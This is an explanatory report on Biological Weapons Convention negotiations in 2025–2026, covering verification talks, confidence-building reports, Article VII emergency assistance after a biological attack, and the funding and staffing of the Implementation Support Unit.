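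The October draft offers each side something. It states that creating the OEWG would not replace or change the 1994 mandate, and suggests that the new group decide which earlier measures deserve "reconsideration, revision or adaptation". This is close to what China has asked for and would save most of the useful earlier work. The Convention would then have two bodies responsible for verification, one of which has been dormant since 2001.

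### The August 2026 compromise

At the August session, the Netherlands led a small group on the list of subjects that the OEWG should discuss. According to CBW Events, the group's facilitator told the plenary on 20 August that the remaining difficulties included what to list and whether any arrangements could be legally binding.

The next day the facilitator offered three new sub-paragraphs to replace two disputed ones. According to the machine-generated United Nations transcript, they follow the structure of Article I:

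- the first covers activities, which some delegations understand to mean those that Article I prohibits;
- the second covers agents and toxins, including their quantities;
- the third covers equipment and means of delivery.

The facilitator said that the group had kept the text general to avoid prescribing too much of what experts should discuss. Meyer asked delegations not to add to it, and none did. He marked it green.

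Borrowing from Article I was clever because every State Party has already accepted its language. Russia, which wants quantities that inspectors can check, can point to the word "quantities". Western governments can answer that Article I mentions quantities only in relation to peaceful purposes. The wording on equipment is also open to dispute. Article I bans equipment designed for using biological agents as weapons, such as a bomb or a sprayer, and a fermenter does not obviously count. Russia may still propose its lists of laboratory equipment in the OEWG, and others may still object that the lists do not belong there.

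Within an hour of the compromise, delegates turned to trade restrictions, and several argued that the text should refer to the Convention as a whole and not single out Article X. Cuba replied that they had just referred to a particular article in the section on verification, so they could do the same for cooperation.

*The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (CBW Events, 2026) reports that almost all the sub-paragraphs on the OEWG's subjects were green by the close of the session. Its account of the day mentions no agreement on binding force. India had also proposed that any verification arrangements should apply in an "equal and non-discriminatory manner" to all States Parties. This could mean equal rules, which few governments would oppose, or an equal number of visits. An inspectorate that visited Samoa as often as the United States would waste most of its time.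 If visits were instead based on where the laboratories are, inspectors would spend most of their time in a few large countries, including India.

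## What has it agreed about declarations, transparency and national laws?

Until a verification system exists, states will have to rely on the confidence-building measures (CBMs), the annual reports they have exchanged since 1987. In August 2026 delegates provisionally agreed on the draft report's entire section on CBMs and transparency. The section would help more states submit reports and would start a review of the forms, but it would not oblige any state to reveal more than it does now.

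A report covers the previous calendar year and is due on 15 April, though late reports are welcome, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *How to submit*. It has a cover sheet and six forms:

| Form | What a state reports |
| --- | --- |
| A | High-containment laboratories and national programmes for defence against biological weapons |
| B | Unusual outbreaks of disease |
| C | How it encourages scientists to publish their results |
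| E | Laws, regulations and other national measures |
| F | Past offensive and defensive weapons programmes, back to 1946 |
| G | Plants that make human vaccines |

States Parties last revised the declaration forms substantially in 1991, before companies began selling made-to-order genes. They have not changed the forms since 2011, when they deleted Form D, on contacts between scientists. Nobody checks the answers, and Daniel Feakes, who heads the ISU, reminded delegates in August 2025 that the forms were not designed for assessing compliance.

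### Who reports, and who reads the reports

A record 113 states reported in 2024, about 60 per cent of the Convention's members. By mid-August 2025 the ISU had received another 102 reports, 14 more than at the same point a year earlier, and expected a new record. Feakes also said, according to the United Nations transcript of the briefing, that the number of States Parties that had never submitted a report fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 by August 2025. Over the same period, the number of reports that arrived on time rose from 39 to 67.

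Practical help probably explains much of the increase. The ISU had held 55 training events since 2022, for 1,888 people from 145 States Parties. BWPP reported that in December 2023 some delegations also thought such help had done more than the 2011 changes to the forms. Donors paid for most of the help, and the ISU warned that the gains could be reversed if donors stopped paying.

It is less clear that many people read the reports. At a workshop in late 2024, the ISU surveyed about 60 national contact points, the officials who handle the Convention for their governments. Only 7 per cent said they regularly looked at other countries' reports, while 59 per cent rarely or never did. The ISU cautioned that the group was not necessarily representative, though these officials are the people one would most expect to read the reports. About 65 per cent of the 2025 reports were open only to States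 Parties, which limits how much outsiders can use them.

### What the draft would change

The fullest public version of the proposals is in the BWC Working Group's draft of October 2025, which delegates have since amended. Its main measures were:

- **Step-by-step reports.** A state that struggles with the forms could submit the ones it can complete and add the rest in later years.
- **Training.** The ISU would run a programme for states that need help, with regular courses at regional and national level and online.
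- **An assistance network.** Experts whom governments nominate and pay for would help other states prepare their reports.
- **A review of the forms.** It would start at the Tenth Review Conference and be open to all interested States Parties. They would then review the forms once in every five-year cycle.

The first three measures mostly extend existing practice. Japan has promoted step-by-step reporting for years, and the ISU's online platform already allows it. A proposal for an assistance network dates from 2012, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025). Steadier funding would be the more useful change, and the October draft would provide it by paying for courses partly from the fixed shares that all members contribute. Iran wanted to keep costs down by training people online. Meyer also thought courses in Geneva would be expensive and suggested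 holding them in the regions.

Bhutan told the Group that small states lack staff and technical capacity more than political will. The ISU's survey partly supports this. A third of respondents spent more than two weeks on their country's report, and about half felt they needed guidance or significant help. But the survey covered officials who had come to a workshop, so it cannot explain why 35 governments had never reported. The ISU said such governments had told it little about their reasons.

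The review is more important because it could change what states report. Iran objected that a new process was unnecessary, since States Parties already update the forms in practice. That argument is weak because the forms have not changed since 2011. The United Kingdom wanted to simplify the cover sheet and expand the forms on laboratories, laws and vaccine plants. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) explains that shorter forms might attract more reports but give other governments less information, while longer ones might deter states from reporting at all.

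The October draft would also have the ISU compile factual information from the reports so that governments could spot trends and needs. Switzerland wanted the ISU to examine the content of submissions, not just count them. Iran wanted assurance that the ISU would not add material from open sources, and Bhutan did not want the exercise to become a ranking of compliance. The draft did not include a regular meeting to discuss the reports, although 77 per cent of the officials in the ISU's survey saw value in one. This seems a missed opportunity, because a state has more reason to report carefully if others will ask about its answers.

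Delegates also disagree about whether reporting is voluntary. Some say it is, while others point out that States Parties are politically bound to report because they agreed by consensus to do it. In August 2025 several delegations proposed settling the question by making the reports mandatory. The draft leaves mandatory declarations to the proposed OEWG.

### Laboratories abroad and voluntary visits

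There have been few specific proposals for new forms, and Russia's is the most contentious. The proposal would add a section to Form A on "military medical biological activities" that a state carries out in other countries, and extend Form G to animal vaccines. Russia argued in August 2025 that states with such activities abroad did not report them, and that this was a serious gap in the system.

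The animal vaccine proposal is sensible, since a plant that makes anthrax vaccine for cattle uses much the same equipment as one that makes vaccine for people. The other proposal would lead to disputes over definitions. Russia would call the Pentagon-funded work in Ukrainian laboratories military activity abroad, while the United States would probably call it public health assistance. If the United States left the section blank, Russia could accuse it of hiding something, but if it listed the laboratories, it would seem to accept Russia's description of them.

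States can use even the existing forms to voice suspicion of each other. In the same debate, Belarus said it wanted assurance that a new biotechnology park in Lithuania would do no work with military uses, and that it hoped Lithuania would report on the park in its CBMs.

The priority for several Western governments was instead to have the report encourage voluntary transparency measures, in which a state opens its laboratories to foreign visitors or lets other countries review its laws. Argentina has explored a regional peer review of this kind within the Organization of American States. Supporters see these exercises as a way to test ideas that might later be useful for verification, while opponents think they distract from negotiating a binding system.

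A host chooses which laboratory to show and when, so visitors learn little about places they are not shown. But visits could give the OEWG some of the practical knowledge it would get from trial inspections. The October draft acknowledged that such activities could not replace verification, and proposed an online platform for sharing lessons from them.

Meyer then cut the transparency text from the draft. In February 2026 he proposed a new paragraph on improving the CBMs, but delegates could not agree on whether or how to list the existing proposals. By 17 August the paragraph had a sentence on each side's concern. One was about whether future discussions of the forms "could" or "will" take into account proposals states had already submitted. The other encouraged states "to consider engaging in additional voluntary transparency measures".

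Russia insisted on "will" because it wanted a guarantee that others would discuss its proposal. Australia, Canada, Japan and the United States preferred "could". Agreeing to "will" would not have committed them to accept the proposal, but it would have guaranteed Russia another chance to raise its complaints about American laboratories.

Russia also wanted to delete the sentence on voluntary measures. It said it would drop a separate paragraph listing proposals for the forms, including its own, only if the text left out other countries' initiatives too. Iran and Cuba also thought the sentence on voluntary measures added nothing. France replied that the Review Conference had asked the Group for measures on transparency as well as confidence-building, and that the section contained no other transparency measures. According to the United Nations transcript, Australia said the sentence might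 be superfluous but did no harm.

### The August compromise

Peru consulted delegations on the paragraph for the rest of the week. On 20 August its facilitator reported only "slight progress", and described the difficulty as finding a balance between new forms and other transparency measures. The next day he presented a text in three parts, which the United Nations transcript records him describing:

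- the first kept the wording on revising the forms that delegates had already agreed, and added a reference to one proposal for the CBMs, presumably Russia's;
- the second included other points that delegations had raised during the week;
- the third covered the voluntary transparency measures and exercises that a few countries had proposed.

Russia had offered to leave out both sides' initiatives, but Peru proposed mentioning both. This was probably easier to accept because each side could show its government something it had asked for. Delegates approved the paragraph that afternoon, and CBW Events noted that this turned the whole section green.

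The compromise does not add a form or arrange any visits. Under the wording discussed on 17 August, States Parties would have prepared changes to the forms for the Eleventh Review Conference. If that timetable still stands, states would use new forms in 2033 at the earliest, more than 40 years after the last major revision. The dispute over laboratories abroad would also become part of the review, where one objection could again prevent a decision.

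### Laws, contact points and laboratory standards

Preparing a CBM report can also help a government carry out the Convention at home. Officials have to find out which laboratories and programmes fall within its jurisdiction, and ministries that rarely discuss biological weapons have to talk to one another. However, the ISU found that many contact points have no legal authority to demand information from other departments. Turnover is another difficulty, as 42 per cent of the officials in its survey had worked on the reports for only one or two years.

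The October 2025 draft encourages every state to establish a national contact point. That would give the ISU and other governments someone to call, but only national law or a government instruction could make other ministries answer that person's questions.

The draft encourages states to review and update their rules on disease surveillance and on dual-use materials and technologies, which have both peaceful and hostile uses. In one respect this is weaker than Article IV, which makes national measures compulsory. A country where a private citizen could legally grow anthrax for an attack is arguably already in breach of that article. The draft is more specific about what governments should review, but it sets no minimum standard or deadline.

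The draft also encourages governments to promote the "highest possible" standards of laboratory biosafety, which protects people from accidental infection, and biosecurity, which protects dangerous material from theft and misuse. It mentions private laboratories as well as research institutes, which is useful because many governments have less contact with companies than with their own laboratories. But it does not name a specific standard, such as ISO 35001 on managing biological risks, or provide for checks that laboratories meet one.

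Help may matter more than the wording for countries that lack lawyers and inspectors. Under the October draft, the ISU would support any state that asked, using money or experts from other States Parties. A government could use this support to draft a law or train inspectors, but one with no interest in doing so would not have to ask. CBW Events reported that delegates agreed in February 2026 on a paragraph encouraging education and awareness-raising.

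The section could still become more contentious. India told the plenary on 21 August that delegates were discussing whether to move the disputed US text on export controls to this section from the part of the report on cooperation. The text would fit better here, since export controls are national laws.

### The Tianjin Guidelines

Lawmakers cannot anticipate every experiment, so many governments also want scientists to follow codes of conduct. The *Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists* are ten principles for institutions that write such codes. They cover matters such as training, managing research risks and taking care over what to publish. Tianjin University, Johns Hopkins University in the United States and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, completed them in 2021.

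States Parties have disagreed about how much approval to express for the principles, though hardly anyone in the Working Group has criticized the principles themselves. China originally wanted "endorse", which would mean approving the content. The October 2025 draft used "welcome", and by August 2026 the text used "acknowledge". Iran suggested "take note", which in UN usage implies neither approval nor disapproval, but China would not accept anything weaker than "acknowledge".

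The August text was already cautious, as States Parties would acknowledge only "the development of" the guidelines, meaning that they had been written. The United States still wanted to delete that sentence, though it accepted the one before it, which encouraged voluntary use of guidelines and codes in general. China asked why, and the US delegation did not give a reason in that debate. Its position is hard to explain by the guidelines' content alone, because an American university helped write them and the United States had supported endorsing them in 2022. The United States may not want the Convention to credit a Chinese initiative.

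Russia proposed the opposite: deleting the general sentence and keeping the one on Tianjin, with a phrase calling the guidelines "a model for voluntary use". India could accept this phrase but wanted the text to be accurate about where the guidelines came from. It pointed out that three non-governmental institutions had produced them outside the Convention, with 20 participants, and that many countries had not taken part. The United Arab Emirates did not want the reference to give the guidelines special status.

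Cuba tried to avoid the verb with wording that encouraged states to use guidelines "including" the Tianjin ones. This was unlikely to satisfy the United States, because encouraging states to use a document goes further than acknowledging that it exists.

The choice of verb would make little practical difference to scientists. Universities can already use the guidelines, and a code affects behaviour mainly when an employer or funder enforces it. A reference in the report might help an official persuade a ministry to adopt a code, and it would give China recognition it has sought since before the 2022 Review Conference. Meyer said he would consult delegations on alternative wording, but CBW Events' reports on the rest of the August session mention no agreement.

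## What help would a state receive after a biological attack?

Article VII of the Convention covers what States Parties owe a member that suffers a biological attack. If a State Party asks for help and the UN Security Council decides that a violation of the Convention has exposed that state to danger, the other members then "provide or support assistance". No state has ever invoked the article, according to UNODA's *Assistance, Response and Preparedness under the Biological Weapons Convention*.

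A victim would almost certainly get some help, because governments and the World Health Organization (WHO) respond to serious outbreaks without needing authorization under the Convention. Article VII adds a duty to help that applies to every member, including those with no ties to the victim. UNODA also describes the article as a deterrent, since a biological weapon is less useful if outside help will limit the damage. But the article can deter an attacker only if the attacker expects that help to arrive.

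### Why the wording is hard to apply

*The Meaning of 'Emergency Assistance'* (Zanders, 2018) traces the article to a British paper of 1968. Some nuclear powers had just promised to help members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty if anyone attacked them with nuclear weapons, and Britain wanted something similar for biological weapons. The provision later disappeared from the draft treaty. In August 1971 Morocco proposed restoring it, but by then negotiators had dropped its original context, the ban on using biological weapons and the procedure for investigating their use.

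As a result, it is unclear which events the article covers. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military facility at Sverdlovsk and killed people nearby. If a similar leak crossed a border, an illegal weapons programme would have put the neighbouring state in danger, which seems to fit the phrase "a result of violation". But Zanders points out that the Security Council's role suggests the article applies only to deliberate attacks. He also notes that only States Parties can violate the Convention, so a strict reading would exclude attacks by terrorists or by a country that never joined.

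### One outbreak, step by step

Suppose doctors in three market towns begin to see pneumonic plague in the same week. Their country has had no plague for decades, and its army has been skirmishing with a neighbour's. The disease spreads through the air, and most patients die unless they get antibiotics within about a day of falling ill.

The health ministry asks the WHO and friendly governments for drugs and laboratory staff. This kind of help doesn't depend on whether the outbreak is natural, which nobody knows yet.

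If the government suspects its neighbour of the attack, it needs evidence. The Convention has no investigators or laboratories, so the government would have to rely on outside bodies, such as the UN Secretary-General's mechanism for investigating alleged use. It is unclear whether those bodies could share their data with the Convention's members.

Next, the government has to work out how to make a request. States Parties have not agreed on a format for requests, or on what the ISU, the depositaries and the Secretary-General should each do when one arrives. Zanders reports that UN officials at a workshop in December 2017 said they would first have to study legal and negotiating documents to find out what action was possible.

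The Security Council is the biggest obstacle. Any of its five permanent members could veto the decision, and one of them might be the attacker or the neighbour's ally. Article VII does not require the Council to name who broke the Convention, so a carefully written resolution could mention only the danger. But declaring a violation without implying who was responsible would be hard, and the government's evidence might still be weak.

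The article also does not specify how much help, or what kind, each state would owe if the Council agreed. States Parties have no shared list of who could send mobile laboratories or medical teams, and no agreed coordinator to match offers with needs. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, the head of the OPCW can start emergency assistance when there is sufficient proof of victims, and the OPCW's Executive Council can approve more by a simple majority.

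The 2016 Review Conference partly addressed the delay by encouraging states that are able to help to do so on request while the Council is still considering the matter. BWPP reported that delegations repeatedly referred to this passage at a preparatory meeting in 2022 because they recognized that waiting could increase suffering. The passage is sensible, but it only encourages help that Article VII would require. It also makes the Council's decision less important in practice, since the most urgent help would already have arrived.

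### What the exercises found

The Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique (FRS), a French research institute, has run three tabletop exercises in which participants acted out the decision to invoke Article VII. All three stopped at the point where the Council would have to act, so they did not test whether help would arrive. The details below come from Zanders (2019), *Triggering BTWC Article VII*, and his research website, The Trench.

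| | Geneva, November 2016 | Lomé, May 2019 | Geneva, August 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 26, from 14 countries | 30, mainly from French-speaking West Africa | 52, most of them diplomats and officials |
| Outbreak | Contagious human disease | Contagious human disease | Anthrax in cattle |
| Request for help under Article VII | Part of the script | Part of the script | Left to the participants, who did not send one |

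In the first two exercises, participants worried that invoking Article VII would escalate the conflict between the victim and the suspected attacker. Invoking it also had important consequences for relief work already under way. Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique's *2016 Tabletop exercise on the implementation of Article VII of the BTWC* (2017) lists what was missing at the time, including a tested procedure and agreements with the international organizations that would have to help.

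For the third exercise, the organizers added a round of talks among neighbouring states before any request. The Trench's *An anthrax attack against cattle* (2019) describes how the victim's government prepared to write to the Security Council but never sent the letter. Instead, it accepted a mediator's offer of assistance and negotiations, partly because the suspected attacker's closest ally agreed to contribute to the relief. The government still believed its neighbour was responsible and kept the option of accusing it later.

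This result depended partly on the exercise's design. The organizers had introduced the talks and withheld the size of the outbreak, and anthrax in cattle kills few people. The Trench acknowledges that a large human epidemic might have led to a different choice. Formal consultations under Article V would be far too slow for an emergency, because the meeting can take place up to 60 days after the request and the report may take months more. The exercise avoided this delay by using informal talks, which an earlier Review Conference had allowed.

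Still, the participants' reasons for hesitating would apply to a real outbreak too. They did not know how far the disease had spread, and felt that a request would hand control of the crisis to the Council. They also wanted better evidence. In the August 2019 exercise, even the findings of a highly qualified national laboratory needed confirmation from another institution, preferably a neutral international one. Requiring such strong proof reduces the risk of blaming an innocent neighbour, but it also delays help.

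States Parties have long assumed that bodies such as the WHO would organize much of the assistance. At the exercise, several international organizations warned that involvement in Article VII might "securitise" their work, and that an investigation that pointed to a culprit could compromise their neutrality in a war zone.

### What governments have proposed

Most of the proposals predate the Working Group. Guthrie wrote in CBW Events that debates on Article VII were probably the most pragmatic he had seen under the Convention. Russia and the United Kingdom submitted a joint paper on the article in 2018, when relations between them were very poor.

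South Africa asked in 2014 how a state should request help, and has since produced several versions of voluntary guidelines with a checklist of information to include. Delegates broadly supported the guidelines in August 2024, and many stressed that the guidelines must stay voluntary, according to CBW Events' *Assistance, response and preparedness under Article VII* (2024). That seems wise, since a state facing an epidemic should not lose help over an incomplete form. After the third exercise, Zanders recommended separating the information the Security Council needs to make a decision from the information donors need to send the right supplies. The guidelines described in the BWC Working Group's draft of October 2025 are mainly for the Council.

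France and India proposed a database of assistance in 2015. The 2016 Review Conference supported the idea, but nine years later the October draft still included a request that States Parties give the ISU the task and the money to build it. The database would list what states could send, including response teams, equipment and individual experts, and only States Parties could see it. The database would save time in a crisis, but listing a resource would not commit a government to send it. CBW Events (2025) reported that several delegations already consider the Article X database underused. An emergency list that nobody updates could be worse than no list if a victim relied on it.

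Russia's main proposal is a system of mobile biomedical units, laboratories and medical teams that can travel to an outbreak. They would be useful in a place like the three market towns, where a local clinic may be unable to confirm plague. Other delegations have hesitated mainly because of the cost. CBW Events noted that most proposals on Article VII would cost the Convention little, but a fleet of laboratories would be expensive. The October draft avoids that expense by including mobile units in the database and leaving each state to run and pay for whatever it offers. Russia would get recognition for its idea, but the number of units and how quickly they could reach an outbreak would depend on what states volunteered.

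The United States and 11 other countries submitted a paper in 2024 on unanswered questions about how to activate Article VII, and the United Kingdom described capabilities it could offer. The October draft encourages governments, international organizations and civil society to hold more exercises and share the lessons widely. It also calls for closer links with the WHO and, because an attack could target livestock or crops, with the World Organisation for Animal Health, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the International Plant Protection Convention. The draft mentions only a "possible coordinating role" for the United Nations, so it remains unclear who would be in charge.

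None of this removes the Security Council from Article VII, because that would require amending the treaty. The draft does ask States Parties to recognize that assistance can come "under different formats and procedures". This would support the practice of helping first and leaving the Council's decision for later, and may help a victim more than the guidelines would. But in 2024 delegates still disagreed about the Council's role, and some preferred to deal with Article VII in a legally binding instrument, which would take years.

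### Whether to separate emergency response from cooperation

States disagree mainly about how Article VII relates to Article X, on peaceful cooperation. Russia wants a clear distinction between the two, but most other states see no need for one, because the same laboratories, nurses and surveillance systems deal with an outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate.

Russia's argument for keeping the two articles separate has legal merit, because Article VII applies only after a violation, while states have a right to take part in cooperation under Article X at any time. If States Parties treated every grant for a hospital laboratory as preparation for an attack, donors might choose which projects to fund in developing countries based on their own security concerns. Keeping the articles separate would also make it easier to see whether states had prepared for an emergency or had only relabelled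 their existing health aid.

But the majority has the better argument about preparedness. In the plague example, doctors need a diagnosis long before anyone knows where the bacteria came from. Deliberate outbreaks are rare, so a laboratory that worked on nothing else would be idle most of the time, and its staff would be out of practice. Russia's mobile units, too, would presumably spend nearly all their time on natural diseases.

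The Trench's *Deciding on emergency assistance in case of biological weapons use* reports that participants in the Lomé exercise spent much of their time on the relationship between ordinary health aid and help under the Convention. The October draft calls on states to identify the "differences, linkages and synergies" between the articles, and recognizes that stronger health systems help with every kind of outbreak.

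### The four linked paragraphs

The dispute affected the wording of the four linked paragraphs that the small group led by Pakistan's Husham Ahmed rewrote in February 2026. The group proposed a single portal that would combine the Article X database, the planned Article VII database and an online platform for exchanging information. Members' fixed contributions would pay the running costs. The October draft had proposed a similar portal that would also have included the system for submitting CBMs.

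Putting two databases in one portal is a reasonable compromise because it keeps the formal distinction between the articles that Russia wants and gives a health ministry only one website to search.

Delegates also argued about whether to list the kinds of help that states might offer. Some preferred a general phrase such as "deployable capabilities relevant to the Convention". Others had put money and political effort into particular offers and wanted the text to acknowledge them. According to CBW Events, one delegate suggested moving the details to a footnote, but another feared a "Pandora's box" of further footnotes. Ahmed told the plenary that everyone could be "equally unhappy" with his solution, which was to keep the examples and add that they were illustrative.

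On 11 February, Russia proposed calling the examples in the Article X paragraph "deployable capabilities". Germany objected that much cooperation is not deployable, and mentioned an intensive-care room it had equipped in an African country. The United Kingdom and Norway also preferred Ahmed's wording. According to the machine-generated United Nations transcript, Russia asked to keep its proposal in brackets, while France was still waiting for instructions because a G7 meeting in Paris had occupied its experts.

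Delegates adopted the package the next day, and Ahmed's approach seems to have survived. None of the five small groups that met in August 2026 dealt with Article VII, which suggests that little of this section was still in dispute. CBW Events reported that the article did come up in the talks on sanctions, where delegates noted that rules on transfers also affect emergency help. For example, a state under sanctions might find the ventilators it needed in the new database but be unable to import them.

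## Who would run and pay for a strengthened convention?

Nearly every measure in the draft report would give more work to the Implementation Support Unit (ISU). The unit has three permanent posts and a fourth that the 2022 Review Conference created for 2023 to 2027 only. According to UNODA, voluntary contributions from States Parties also paid for ten fixed-term staff in 2024, so most of the unit's staff that year depended on donors.

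The budget is small too. The philosopher Toby Ord put it at $1.4 million a year in *The Precipice* (2020), less than the budget of an average McDonald's restaurant. The 2022 decisions raised it somewhat. By comparison, the OPCW has about 500 staff and costs about €82 million a year, a figure the US delegation gave in December 2024, according to CBW Events' *End of the first week* (2024).

Much of this gap exists because the two bodies do different work. The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 2024, while the ISU has no inspectors. But the OPCW also ran 97 training and similar events that year, which would be a heavy workload for the ISU's four staff.

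### How the Convention runs short of money

The UN provides rooms and administrative support for the Convention's meetings, and States Parties reimburse it. The Seventh BWC Review Conference (2011) specified that the programme between review conferences must not cost the UN's regular budget anything. The money comes from assessed contributions, so there is little other funding available when some governments pay late or not at all. Even governments that pay promptly can cause a shortage, because invoices go out only shortly before the year begins and payments take time to arrive, as BWPP explained in 2017.

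The shortage nearly closed the ISU that year. An appeal to States Parties, reproduced in Arms Control Law's *Pay up in the name of BW disarmament* (2017), warned that the available money would cover staff contracts only until the end of April. The December meeting was also at risk.

In 2018 States Parties had to cut a day from the formal part of their annual meeting. They met informally that day without interpreters, which put some delegates at a disadvantage. BWPP noted that another weapons treaty with similar finances, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, had already lost its support unit for lack of money.

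The 2018 meeting responded by creating a Working Capital Fund, a voluntary reserve that covers bills until expected contributions arrive. It held about $275,000 in November 2019, perhaps a fifth of a year's costs. Reaching Critical Will's *2018 Biological Weapons Convention Meeting of States Parties* points out that the fund does not solve the core problem. A reserve can help with late payments, but it will eventually run out if some states never pay.

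Finances have improved since then. BWPP reported in 2023 that more states were paying on time and that some had cleared old debts. Many delegations still raised finances in December 2024, though that month's Meeting of States Parties (MSP) did not get to the budget.

### Seven posts and a longer list of tasks

Under the BWC Working Group's draft of October 2025, the fourth post in the Implementation Support Unit would become permanent and States Parties would add three more, for a total of seven. The three new posts would cover the cooperation mechanism, the science mechanism and all the other new tasks in Annex I, but the draft does not divide the posts among these tasks. Annex III, on the science mechanism, also mentions three posts, but these are presumably the same ones, since the total is seven.

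Three people would have a lot to do. The ISU would run the cooperation fund, organize the scientists' meetings, train officials, build an emergency assistance database and help states draft laws. The draft also makes the ISU the secretariat for the proposed OEWG on verification, without mentioning any extra staff for that work.

Seven staff is also fewer than the 14 the ISU would have had in 2024 with four regular posts and ten donor-funded ones. If donors treated the new posts as replacements for the ones they had been paying for, the ISU could end up with more work and fewer staff.

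Delegates agreed on the ISU paragraph in February 2026 but left the number of new posts blank, because they could not know how many the ISU would need until they had finished the report. This is logical, but it means the cost is settled last. Meyer had told delegates in December 2024 to talk to their finance ministries early. Without enough money and staff, he said, "we will be setting the mechanisms up for failure".

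One change in the October draft would cost nothing. The ISU, which now has to be renewed at each Review Conference, would continue "unless decided otherwise", so a state that wanted to close it would have to persuade all the others.

### How many days of meetings?

The table adds up a typical year between Review Conferences, using the October 2025 figures and assuming that the MSP still lasts three days:

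| Body | Days a year |
| --- | --- |
| OEWG on verification | 20 |
| MSP, including its day as the cooperation mechanism's Advisory Group | 3 |
| Cooperation mechanism's Steering Group | up to 4 |
| Science mechanism's Review Group | 4 |
| Science mechanism's Reporting Committee | 6 |
| **Total** | **up to 37** |
| Working Group and MSP, 2023–2026 | 18 |

The number of meeting days would roughly double, not counting any temporary groups of scientists. The cost might not rise as fast, since 14 of the 37 days are for smaller or more specialized meetings. The OEWG's 20 days, which are provisional, make up more than half of the total.

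Small delegations would find this harder than one would expect from the number of days, because the two mechanisms would need national experts as well as diplomats. In February 2026 delegates agreed that assessed contributions would pay for the experts on the Reporting Committee, and that temporary groups could use a mix of assessed and voluntary contributions.

### New financial rules

The October draft would have each Review Conference adopt a single five-year budget covering the annual meetings, the next Review Conference and its Preparatory Committee. Each year, States would receive an invoice for their share, with a due date. The draft would also fix the Review Conference at three weeks and the Preparatory Committee at one. States Parties now decide these lengths only in the year before, which makes the meetings hard to budget for.

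With a five-year budget, money could also keep coming in even if a procedural dispute prevented the MSP from adopting an agenda. But inflation could reduce what that budget buys. The OPCW (2025) attributes its recent financial difficulties to more than a decade of declining purchasing power, and it had to ask its members for a significant budget increase for 2024–2025.

The October draft includes a 5 per cent contingency for costs above the estimates and for unplanned spending that States Parties approve. If prices rose by 3 per cent a year, average costs over the five years would be about 6 per cent above the first year's. Unless the estimates had allowed for inflation, it alone would use up the contingency.

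The Working Capital Fund's new target would be one full year's costs. That would be enough to cover a very bad year, but contributions would remain voluntary, and the target would rise as the new bodies raised the Convention's costs. To reach it, States Parties would have to contribute several times what the fund held in 2019.

The draft sets no penalty for states in arrears. Those that have failed to meet their commitments for three or more consecutive years could be offered a payment plan. According to CBW Events, Meyer suggested in August 2025 moving the text on arrears out of the section on cooperation, which made it less of a threat to countries seeking assistance.

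The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stricter rule, under which a member that owes two full years' contributions loses its vote in the OPCW. That penalty would have little effect in a body that decides by consensus rather than by vote. States Parties would instead have to stop governments in arrears from blocking decisions, and those governments would first have to agree to the change.

### What may the annual meeting decide?

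The new bodies would need someone to make decisions between Review Conferences, such as who replaces a member, which projects to approve and how to pay for unexpected work. The Meeting of States Parties (MSP) is the obvious place to make them, but States Parties disagree about whether it has the authority.

Some governments insist that only a Review Conference can take decisions for the Convention. Others reply that a Review Conference can delegate any of its powers to another meeting. According to Guthrie, one question raised in the August 2025 debate was why states should be trusted to decide wisely only once every five years, when the same states attend both meetings, often in the same room.

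The 2022 Review Conference's wording supports both sides. It allows the MSP to take "necessary actions" on budgetary, financial and organizational matters, which clearly gives it some power to decide. But that power covers only managing the programme between conferences, and the MSP is merely to "consider" how States Parties are carrying out the Conference's other decisions.

The practical case for a stronger Meeting of States Parties (MSP) is that cooperation projects and scientific warnings cannot wait five years for the next Review Conference. Opponents worry that the MSP could gradually change what a Review Conference had agreed. This worry is a little hard to understand as long as the MSP works by consensus, because any state could block a change it disliked. It makes more sense for a small delegation, which might miss an important decision at one of many meetings.

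The hardest case is a Review Conference that cannot agree on whom to appoint. Without a Steering Group, nobody would put together a programme of cooperation projects, and without a Reporting Committee, the science mechanism would not produce its main report. CBW Events reported that in February 2026 delegates asked whether the mechanisms should then stall for five years or the next MSP should try to resolve the matter.

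The precedent for passing the question to the MSP is the work programme for 2018 to 2020. A Review Conference normally decides the work programme, but the 2016 Review Conference delegated that decision to the 2017 MSP (BWPP, *The 2018 Meeting of States Parties*, 2018), and the result was useful.

But the precedent depended on the 2016 conference agreeing by consensus to pass on the task, and a future conference might be too divided to do even that. States Parties could avoid this risk by writing the delegation into the mechanisms' rules in advance. The 2017 MSP was also nearly cancelled for lack of money, and cancelling it would have left the Convention without a programme.

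Procedural disputes could also prevent an MSP from appointing a committee's members, even if it had the power to do so. When Russia repeated its procedural objections in December 2025, the Chair, Clare Walsh of Australia, called a 20-minute break for negotiations. The break lasted 90 minutes, according to CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025), and produced no agreement.

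Delegates have considered some ways around the problem. One proposal in August 2025 was for the President of the Review Conference to select the Steering Group. The President might also take on other tasks between conferences, although it is unclear whether this would be the President of the last conference or the next. Keeping members in office until they are replaced would be simpler, but it would not help with the first appointments.

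In August 2026 delegates also approved several passages that leave a decision to "States Parties" without specifying a meeting. States Parties could use the written silence procedure or, to fill a vacancy, meet informally. This seems sensible for small matters but is less suitable for spending. In February, delegates asked who would decide how to pay for a temporary group that States Parties had created in writing, and they received no answer.

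Delegates had still not settled the MSP's role when the August session closed.

### Should the Convention have its own organization?

Several governments think a larger Implementation Support Unit would be a stopgap. They want an organization with its own staff, budget and governing body, like the one for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The United States and six other governments made the most detailed Western proposal so far in November 2024. The US delegation suggested a lean organization at about half the OPCW's cost. The organization's familiarization visits, which would also cover biodefence sites, might replace routine verification visits. When asked, the delegation said that the familiarization visits would not be voluntary.

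The US delegation compared the Working Group's seven topics to car parts, which do not make a car until someone assembles them. Sweden asked whether the Convention needed a Fiat Uno or a school bus, and preferred the Fiat, as did Italy. Kazakhstan asked how delegates would make sure the wheels fitted.

Kazakhstan has proposed its own body, an International Agency for Biological Security. By December 2024 it had produced a third version of its concept paper and a list of elements for the agency's statute. It had also changed "safety" in the name to "security", which many delegations welcomed. That month the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a resolution encouraging the Working Group to consider such an agency, among other institutional arrangements. The resolution helped diplomatically but did not commit any government to paying for an agency.

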